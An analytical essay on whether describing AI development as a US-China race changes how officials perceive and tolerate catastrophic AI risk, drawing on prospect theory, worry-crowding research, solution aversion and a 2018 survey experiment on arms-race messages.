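# Does framing AI as a race change how decision makers perceive catastrophic risk?

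## What a race frame is and what it might change

Politicians, officials and company leaders often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article about the technology industry's part in spreading race talk, describes SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature considered in 2024. The bill would have required AI companies to run safety tests on their powerful models before releasing them. The article also quotes a website, paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that described the bill in terms of a race instead, warning Californians that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

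A legislator who thinks of SB 1047 as a testing rule has to weigh the cost of the tests against the accidents they might prevent, while one who thinks of it as a gift to China also has to weigh the advantage China might gain. Race talk could make decision makers, meaning the legislators, officials, military officers and company leaders whose choices shape AI, see more or less danger of a catastrophe. It could also leave their estimate of the danger unchanged but make them more willing to accept it.

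Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the systems' own behaviour. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Many specialists take the risk seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 statement, signed by leading experts, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

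### Two kinds of framing

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features and plays down others. Researchers use the word in two senses. In equivalence framing, two wordings report the same facts. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. In emphasis framing, the speaker chooses which facts to stress, as opponents of SB 1047 did when they talked about China and left out the tests.

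People can frame the same fact about the AI competition in different ways. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. One could say that American systems still lead by two percent or that Chinese systems trail by only two percent, and both would describe the same gap. Race talk usually adds claims to the facts. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring the United States to be "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It was claiming that there is a contest and that dominance is the prize, and implying that going slowly is how one loses.

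If patients refuse an operation because the surgeon described the same odds in terms of deaths instead of survivors, only the wording can be responsible, and their reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. But if a legislator turns against SB 1047 after hearing about China, she may have learnt something relevant, or think she has, so the effect of race talk on her judgement doesn't prove bias. A survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts and compare the answers, can show that a race text changed people's answers. On its own, it may not show whether the racing language or the added information about China caused the change.

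Claims made within a race frame can also contradict each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk in asking the industry to slow down. President Trump replied two days later that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He cast the proposal as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

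### Three versions of the race

A race frame describes AI development as a contest that one country or company will win and the others will lose. It comes in three versions, which speakers mix freely.

The most familiar AI race is between countries, America and China, but people disagree about what winning it means. According to Transformer, many officials in the Biden years thought of it as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and feared that China would build it first. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is closer to a competition for market share. An official who thinks like Sacks can discuss the race without catastrophe coming up, because winning in that sense doesn't require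 a system that could escape control.

In the company version of the race frame, the competitors are firms. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who counts two simultaneous arms races, one among a small number of companies and one between the United States and China. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies. If so, the remedy is quite different, because Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a state, but that stopping one between states is much harder. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a motive to talk about China instead of its domestic competitors.

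Another version of the race frame is a sprint to a finish line, either AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. The reasoning behind such proposals is that advanced AI could speed up its own improvement, so a small lead would become permanent.

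Critics deny that the AI race has a finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI knowledge leaks so fast that racing ahead tends to help rivals advance too. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. They concede that self-improving AI might produce a lasting lead, but expect hardware and electricity constraints to hinder it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies.

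The finish-line version is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It makes losing look unbearable, which is a reason to take risks. But it also assumes a machine powerful enough to let its owner dominate the world, and anyone who believes that has some reason to wonder whether the owner could control the machine.

### The talk and the competition

People can describe AI development as a race when it isn't one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also separates whether people are hurrying from whether hurrying serves their own interests. Her example is a group of champions furiously playing chess where all the prizes are for checkers, which is a bad strategy. Similarly, several cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies get one, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because, as Grace points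 out, people use the race to justify imposing large burdens on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications depend on the incentives being those of a race, not just on people hurrying.

The evidence on whether China is hurrying towards superintelligence is mixed but leans towards no. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, which focuses on spreading applications through the economy. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions only exploring paths to general AI. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want AGI, but they have far less money behind them than their American counterparts. Rendall and colleagues reach much the same view, and add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd for a country in a race.

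A false description can still change policy, though, and the new policy can make the description true. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) attribute the race frame's power to this self-fulfilling effect. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the essays, expects leaders who believe in a finish line nobody can locate to adopt a single rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). Arbel and Tokson call the mechanism a security dilemma, in which each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and prompts it to invest more.

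This makes the effect of the framing hard to isolate outside the laboratory. An official who accepts a risk she would once have refused may be responding to the race framing, or to real competition that would have pressured her whatever anyone called it.

### Four things that could change

"Does race talk make officials care less about catastrophe?" is really several questions, and the answers can differ.

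| Outcome | What it is | A question that would get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | How likely and how severe a person thinks a harm is | How likely is it that people lose control of AI, and how bad would that be? |
| Attention | How much time and thought a person gives to a harm, whatever probability they assign to it | When did your office last discuss it? |
| Acceptable risk | The highest probability of a harm that a person would tolerate in return for some benefit | What chance of it would you run to stay ahead of China? |
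| Policy priority | Where a harm ranks when people allot money, law and authority | What would you cut to pay for preventing it? |

Acceptable risk is the one most easily confused with perceived risk. In an invented example, a legislator must vote on whether a company may build a system that she thinks has a 5 percent chance of escaping human control. She counts loss of control as a loss of 100 points and the system's benefits as a gain of 2. If she weighs expected gains against expected losses, she will accept a chance of up to 2 percent, so she votes no.

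Then an official tells her that China has a 40 percent chance of getting there first if the company waits, and that going ahead would remove that chance. She counts a Chinese victory as a loss of 20 points. Going ahead is now worth 2 points in benefits plus 8 points (40 percent of 20) in avoided losses, so the highest chance of catastrophe she will tolerate rises to 10 percent. She votes yes. She still puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, because the briefing contained nothing about it. A pollster who asked her only how dangerous AI is would conclude that the briefing had no effect on her.

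Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has come close to this reasoning in public. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying, when he ordered AI into a range of military systems, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting AI to pursue the aims people intend). He does not say that the risks of imperfect alignment are small. We can't tell from one sentence whether the idea of a race raised his tolerance for those risks or whether he would have said something similar anyway.

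In a passage that Rendall and colleagues reproduce, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, suggest that a race could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. They offer this forecast as a warning, though Wang had used the race frame himself in January 2025, when he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the stronger charge that AI technologists are already using the supposed arms race to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. This charge can be checked where the thresholds are written down, because they record how much risk was considered acceptable.

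The other outcomes can also change independently. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies have dismissed AI leaders' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Calling the concerns "overblown" is a statement about perceived risk. According to Transformer, Axios reporters who spoke privately with President Biden's senior officials found that every conversation came back to China. Those officials may have thought AI quite dangerous but still given their attention to chips. A harm can also become a lower policy priority without anyone's private estimate of it changing, for instance because party leaders want a vote. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The moratorium did not pass, and a legislator's vote on it would have been weak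 evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was.

### How the frame spread

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its "New Generation AI Development Plan" with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Also in 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a remark that Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, took as a sign of a belief growing in many countries. (Putin mentioned threats that are difficult to predict in the same breath. People quote that part less.)

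Descriptions of AI as a competition predate China's 2017 plan. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched for them in more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. The number of such articles kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The count included rivalries between companies and "battles for talent", which may explain the early peak. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to argue for change, and the Americans who did so came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

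The race frame then moved into official policy. A national commission led by Schmidt warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and by 2025 the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Companies also promoted the frame, often while arguing against regulation.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about the frame almost as soon as it took hold. They argued that the narrative and an actual race could each encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected something real, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states were announcing large ambitions, and they asked how else the rush might be described to encourage collaboration. The five-page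 paper offers an argument and does not measure the effect. An article in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) made the point about narrative more bluntly, saying the real danger to each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

Much of the writing on race talk comes from overlapping groups of its critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, also co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, so agreement between his own writing and that article is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

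### Winning and safety in one message

Many speakers call for winning the AI race and making AI safe at the same time, a practice known as dual-track messaging. The best-known argument for it comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and use the time to work on alignment.

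Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes the government would want to make the purchase, and they see little concern for alignment in the current administration. The plan also assumes that China would not respond as America pulled ahead.

Amodei wants to slow down, but The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports that he thinks the United States can do so only as far as China won't catch up. On this view, the size of the lead limits how cautious the United States can be, and if the lead is anything like the two percent that Abiri reported, there is little room for caution.

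## Why race talk could lower or raise concern about catastrophe

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat a technological lead as a reserve that a country can use up to be more cautious. An official who sees the lead this way may be glad to have it. An official who sees the lead as the country's normal position will see using it up as a loss, and psychologists have found that people often gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for an equivalent gain.

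Race talk could change how people judge a catastrophe in several other ways. Some would make decision makers worry less about it or tolerate more risk of it, and others would make them worry more. Most of the original studies are about epidemics, climate change or markets, so for AI they offer only predictions. These predictions concern different outcomes, so several could come true in the same person.

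### Gambling to avoid a loss

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described as 400 people certainly dying or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Seventy-eight percent of this group chose the gamble. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980) reports an earlier sample in which the share choosing the gamble rose from 24 percent with the first wording to 87 percent with the second.

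Their explanation is prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point they regard as neutral, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. Likewise, 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so the gamble looks better than the certain deaths. Certainty also makes a loss feel worse. Most respondents disliked a sure loss of 75 lives more than an 80 percent chance of losing 100, although the gamble loses 80 on average.

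A person's reference point can stay the same while their fortunes change. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 by the last race of the day. If he still compares his position with the money he arrived with, a long shot is a chance to break even, and long shots are in fact most popular in the last race.

Race talk could have this effect if it makes holding the lead the reference point, so that anything less counts as a loss, and makes that loss look certain if the country is cautious. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, did both in September 2026 when he said that there can't be a moratorium on AI development without losing the edge to China (Reuters, quoted in Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

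In an invented example, a country's technological lead is worth 100 points. If it develops AI cautiously, it will certainly keep 50 of them. If it races, it has a 46 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 54 percent chance of keeping nothing, perhaps because an accident wipes out its AI industry. Racing keeps 46 points on average, so an official who compared only the averages would choose caution.

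Under prospect theory, how an option feels is the number of points gained or lost, raised to the power of 0.88 (an exponent researchers commonly use), times the probability.

| How the official counts | Caution | Racing | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As gains, starting from no lead | 50^0.88 = 31.27 | 0.46 × 100^0.88 = 26.47 | Caution |
| As losses, starting from the full lead | −(50^0.88) = −31.27 | −(0.54 × 100^0.88) = −31.07 | Racing, by 0.20 |

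The odds and the final results are the same in both rows. In prospect theory, losses also hurt more than equal gains please, but including this effect would multiply both figures in the bottom row by the same number, so the choice would not change.

The wording changes how much risk the official will accept, while her perceived risk stays at 54 percent. The highest chance of losing everything that she will tolerate is about 45.7 percent when she counts gains and about 54.3 percent when she counts losses. On this curve, the wording alone changes the decision only if perceived risk falls between those two limits. An official who puts the chance of losing everything at 20 percent will race under either description, and one who puts it at 80 percent will refuse under either.

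I left out one part of the theory, the weights that people give to probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman found that people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which would widen the gap between the two rows, and overweight low ones. An official who thinks loss of control has a 1 percent chance may therefore act as if it were more likely and choose caution, even when thinking in terms of losses. In a review of research on responses to long-term risks, however, Weber (2006) notes that people sometimes ignore small risks altogether, for instance when they decline subsidized flood insurance. Prospect theory therefore supports a firm prediction only for people who think the gamble could easily fail.

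Prospect theory also predicts that some race talk will make people more careful. The White House's "global dominance" is a prize that the country doesn't yet hold, so an official who sees it as a gain should prefer a certain share of it to a gamble on all of it. The player's position matters as well as the wording, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests the effect of position in a laboratory game. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal in their disease problem among physicians and university faculty, though officials may reason differently from either group.

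### Running out of worry, or of time

Weber describes evidence that people have what researchers call a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. In the study she relies on most, Argentine farmers made planting decisions for an imaginary season and rated several worries from 0 to 10, then repeated the exercise with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about climate rose and their worry about the political situation fell, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

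If worry about AI worked the same way, fear of China would leave people less worried about losing control of AI. But fewer than thirty farmers answered, and they all saw the forecast second, so some may just have tired of the question about politics.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave everyone a new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before, and on the fourth their rating fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent to 0.064 percent.

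In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. An early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported that people whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to worry more about climate change as well.

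Critics of talk about extinction often say that it distracts from harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments and found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, headlines about catastrophe lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared in the next, which had 4,800 participants. The experiments show that one worry about AI need not crowd out another, but no group saw headlines about a race with China, so they don't show what a geopolitical worry would do. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, but cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

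The safer prediction is that race talk reduces attention to catastrophe and leaves perceived risk roughly unchanged. Even that may be harmful in a legislature, because a committee that spends its hearing on chip exports can't use that time to discuss loss of control, however alarming its members find it.

Two related effects would change the other outcomes. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* raises the possibility that people facing an urgent threat deliberately give a slower hazard lower priority and accept more of it. That would raise acceptable risk even if people had not used up their capacity for worry. Weber also describes a single-action bias, in which people who take one step against a danger feel relieved and take no more. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops, though they may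 also have needed insurance less. An official who is uneasy about AI could vote for data centres to keep ahead of China and feel that she has dealt with AI.

### Doubting a danger because of its remedy

People sometimes disbelieve in a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this by giving people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with different remedies attached. Among Republicans, 22 percent believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market green technology, according to *How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate* (2014). The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

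Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don’t accept climate science* (2014) reports figures of 17 percent and 64 percent on another measure, agreement with the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. Liberals who favoured gun control showed a similar pattern when they judged data on violent crime. In Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell's explanation was that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

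Race talk gives people a new reason to dislike AI regulation. According to Abiri, the arms race narrative turns regulation into a handicap, and he quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America will beat China through innovation, not by saddling developers with "European-style regulations". Someone who accepts this has to see a safety test as helping China. Solution aversion predicts that they will then begin to doubt the danger the test is meant to address. Unlike the gamble to avoid a loss, this would lower perceived risk itself.

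Trump's remarks in September 2026 fit the pattern. Chen (2026), citing Reuters in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, says that Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that won't happen and that, when asked about slowing down, he said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead. He may have dismissed the danger because he disliked the idea of slowing down, but he may equally have seen no reason to slow down because he had already dismissed the danger.

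One way to tell these apart is to change the remedy and see whether belief in the danger changes with it. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. People who are keen to beat China should like such export controls better than a testing rule. If solution aversion is at work, they should also find the danger more believable when it is presented with export controls than with a testing rule.

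### "China will do it anyway"

Someone can take the danger seriously, have no objection to regulation, and still think caution is pointless because a rival will keep developing AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this argument as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability. The number ψ measures how much the rival's capability reduces the country's security.

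If ψ is 1 and both countries start at 100, each has a security of zero. If one pauses while the other advances to 120, the first falls to −20 and the second rises to 20. If both advance to 120, both stay at zero. Whatever the other does, each country does better by advancing, so both advance, neither gains anything, and they have less time to make their systems safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose what is best for themselves and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

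The formula contains no term for catastrophe, however, so it couldn't have shown any safety benefit from caution, even for a country acting alone. Suppose each country's AI has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills people everywhere. If both countries race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75 percent. If one stops, it is 5 percent. Stopping alone therefore lowers the risk by 4.75 percentage points, which may or may not justify falling behind. It would fail to lower the risk only if the rival's progress would cause the same catastrophe regardless.

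The belief that someone else will act anyway can also serve as an excuse. In the laboratory markets of *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), each trade earned the traders money and cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, any trader could serve all the customers, so a trade that one person refused would go to somebody else. There, 83 percent of participants tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains at a large cost in donations. In two markets where a refusal could prevent a trade, 16 percent and 32 percent did, although participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in all the markets.

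Traders also traded more when Ziegler and colleagues gave them information suggesting that many others were trading. This is good evidence that traders' beliefs about others matter, not just the structure of the market. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 used the same excuse for arms sales, arguing that if Britain stopped supplying weapons, someone else would.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested the effect of wording alone, so their study is closer to race talk. They offered about 2,400 Germans choices such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris or a €110 train ride with far lower emissions. Some participants also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, this kind of statement made people more likely to choose the polluting option, especially for travel and clothing. But experiments by Bartling and Özdemir (2023),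 in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, suggest that people use this excuse less where there is a clear social norm against the conduct.

For AI, the belief that the rival won't slow down has some basis. Beijing rejected Amodei's plan in September 2026, and Chinese AI experts also rejected calls to slow down, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). But the plan included cutting off China's chips, so Beijing's answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally.

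Race talk that strengthens this belief should lead decision makers to accept more risk and give unilateral safety measures lower priority. It gives them no reason to think AI is less dangerous. If anything, two countries racing to build AI should look more dangerous to them than one country building it alone.

### Making the worst case easy to picture

People often judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. Race talk is full of threats, so it might make AI disasters easier to imagine and raise perceived risk.

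Talk about AI catastrophe can raise concern about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 percent to 70 percent at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates least, which suggests that well-briefed officials would change theirs less than this audience did. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines had a smaller effect, raising ratings of AI's capacity to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their participants read only five headlines with their lead texts and hadn't chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

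Race talk usually presents a Chinese victory, rather than an AI catastrophe, as the worst case. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people have trouble engaging with extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the scenario. Weber makes the related point that people think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, and that the concrete thoughts carry the emotion. Loss of control may seem distant and abstract, and so stir less emotion than a Chinese company's next model, which is near and has a name.

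Race talk could make losing to a rival vivid while leaving loss of control over AI as vague as before. Perceived risk of catastrophe would rise only if fear of the rival spread to the technology. That can happen, since worry about COVID-19 was associated with more worry about climate change.

The phrase "arms race" may help concern about catastrophe spread. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that popular discussion often invokes the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, although scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. The association may matter more for perceived risk than the label's accuracy. When psychologists had people rate 81 hazards, nuclear fallout ranked at the extreme of what they call dread, a combination of catastrophic consequences and a feeling of having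 no control. If the phrase transfers some of that dread to AI, people should rate AI as more dangerous. The word "race" alone might instead recall the race to the Moon, which few people dreaded.

Fear of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make people cautious, though, because they can perceive a risk as high and still accept it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite widespread fears that the weapons could wipe out much of humanity.

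### Bringing in the security officials

Race talk also affects which officials deal with AI. It is a form of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Once a government regards AI as a security matter, defence and intelligence officials get a say in it. Part of their job is to plan for disasters that probably won't happen, so they might pay more attention to catastrophic risk than a commerce department would, and find money for it more easily.

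People who plan against enemies might also look for the wrong disaster, because they readily think of an enemy misusing AI and less readily of an accident in their own laboratories. Weber summarizes research suggesting that members of hierarchical groups tend to see technological risks as opportunities, and that familiarity makes hazards seem smaller. Both findings could apply to militaries, which are very hierarchical and used to dangerous machines. Hegseth, whose department would have much of the say, has already ranked the risk of imperfect alignment below the risk of moving too slowly. This mechanism should therefore raise attention and policy priority for misuse by rivals, but its effect on concern about loss of control is much less certain.

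### Predictions that could fail

| Mechanism | Predicted effect of race talk | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling to avoid a loss | Acceptable risk rises; perceived risk stays the same | People who read that caution loses half the lead accept no more risk than people who read that it keeps half |
| Finite pool of worry | Worry about catastrophe falls, and perceived risk may fall with it | Worry about catastrophe holds steady or rises as worry about China rises |
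| Finite pool of attention | Attention falls; perceived risk stays the same | Hearings and news coverage give catastrophe as much time when race talk increases |
| Solution aversion | Perceived risk falls among people who dislike the remedy | Their estimates of the danger are the same whether the remedy is a slowdown or something that helps to beat China |
| Belief that the rival will go ahead | Acceptable risk rises; unilateral caution drops in policy priority | People who learn that the rival has stopped accept as much risk as people who learn that it is carrying on |
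| Easily imagined worst cases | Perceived risk rises | Threat messages about China leave estimates of loss of control unchanged |
| Nuclear associations | Perceived risk rises | "Arms race" and "competition" produce the same estimates of danger |
| Arrival of security officials | Attention and policy priority rise, mainly for misuse | Security agencies that take over AI policy give catastrophe no more time or money than the civilian agencies did |

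## Experiments that test race messages on the public

No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions directly, by giving some people a text that describes AI development as a race, giving others a matching text that doesn't mention a race, and asking everyone how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers have run similar experiments in which they urged Americans to stay ahead of China after telling all of them that an arms race had begun, told people that other countries were building autonomous weapons, showed people headlines about extinction, or swapped the words "war" and "race" in an article about the climate.

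The participants were members of the public, so their answers are evidence about decision makers only to the extent that officials react to a one-paragraph message as the public does, or care what voters think.

### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to testing race messages directly. In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them. Partway through, everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read only this, while three other groups of about 500 each also read a further message.

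People in the nationalist group read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. They also read part of a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project.

People in the war-risks group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they did not fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents such as a rapid automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. Their text ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity group read an identical warning about accidents, but their text ended with Stephen Hawking's view instead. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but added that researchers could "create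 AI for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might exacerbate the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The averages below are calculated from the percentages for each answer in *Appendix B* of the report, leaving out the roughly 13 percent who didn't know.

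| Group | Agree: invest in military AI | Average score | Agree: cooperate with China | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.44 |
| War risks | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe found that only the war-risks message had an effect, and only on responses to the statement about military investment. The nationalist message, the closest to what politicians say about winning, did not increase support for investment. Average support in that group was slightly below the control group's, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

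### How large the one effect was

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, Zhang and Dafoe write that the war-risks message reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The share who agreed fell by three points, from 49 to 46 percent, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent figure therefore does not mean that support fell by 27 points or that about a quarter of the supporters changed their minds.

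The 27 percent is apparently a relative fall in the average score. The average fell from 0.62 to 0.43, a drop of 0.19 points or about 30 percent, which is close to the published figure. But this percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.62 to 3.43, or 5 percent. Their executive summary, which says that the information about risks "slightly decreases" support, is a better guide than the chapter.

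The effect may also be due to chance. The gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference produced by chance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every 80 single comparisons. The experiment compared each of three messages with the control group on two statements, for a total of six comparisons. Even if none of the messages had any effect, there was about a 7 percent chance that at least one gap would be this large.

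The war-risks and common-humanity groups read the same warning about systems that nobody fully controls, yet only the war-risks group became less keen on military AI. If this effect is real, the warning was not enough on its own to cause it. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning's effect. If the hopeful ending did, then sounding optimistic in a speech that warns about loss of control could weaken the warning.

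### Wanting to race and to cooperate

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did not treat racing China and cooperating with it as alternatives, though commentators tend to. The correlation between their answers to the statements on military investment and cooperation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the more people favoured military investment, the more they opposed cooperation, and 0 would mean that the answers were unrelated. The correlation was −0.12 among people who had read about the risks of war, −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 in the nationalist group and −0.01 in the common-humanity group (*Appendix C*). Reading about war may have made a few more people see a conflict between the two policies, but the correlation was weak even in that group.

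Zhang and Dafoe concluded that campaigners would have to explain the trade-off, perhaps in opinion articles or videos, by arguing that American investment in military AI makes cooperation less likely. But the respondents may have been right not to see a trade-off. The statement about cooperation gave common safety standards as an example, and a country can build military AI and still agree to them.

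Someone can agree in a poll that the United States must keep up with China without rejecting caution, so officials who cite public support for competing as a reason to avoid safety agreements are drawing a conclusion that the polls don't justify.

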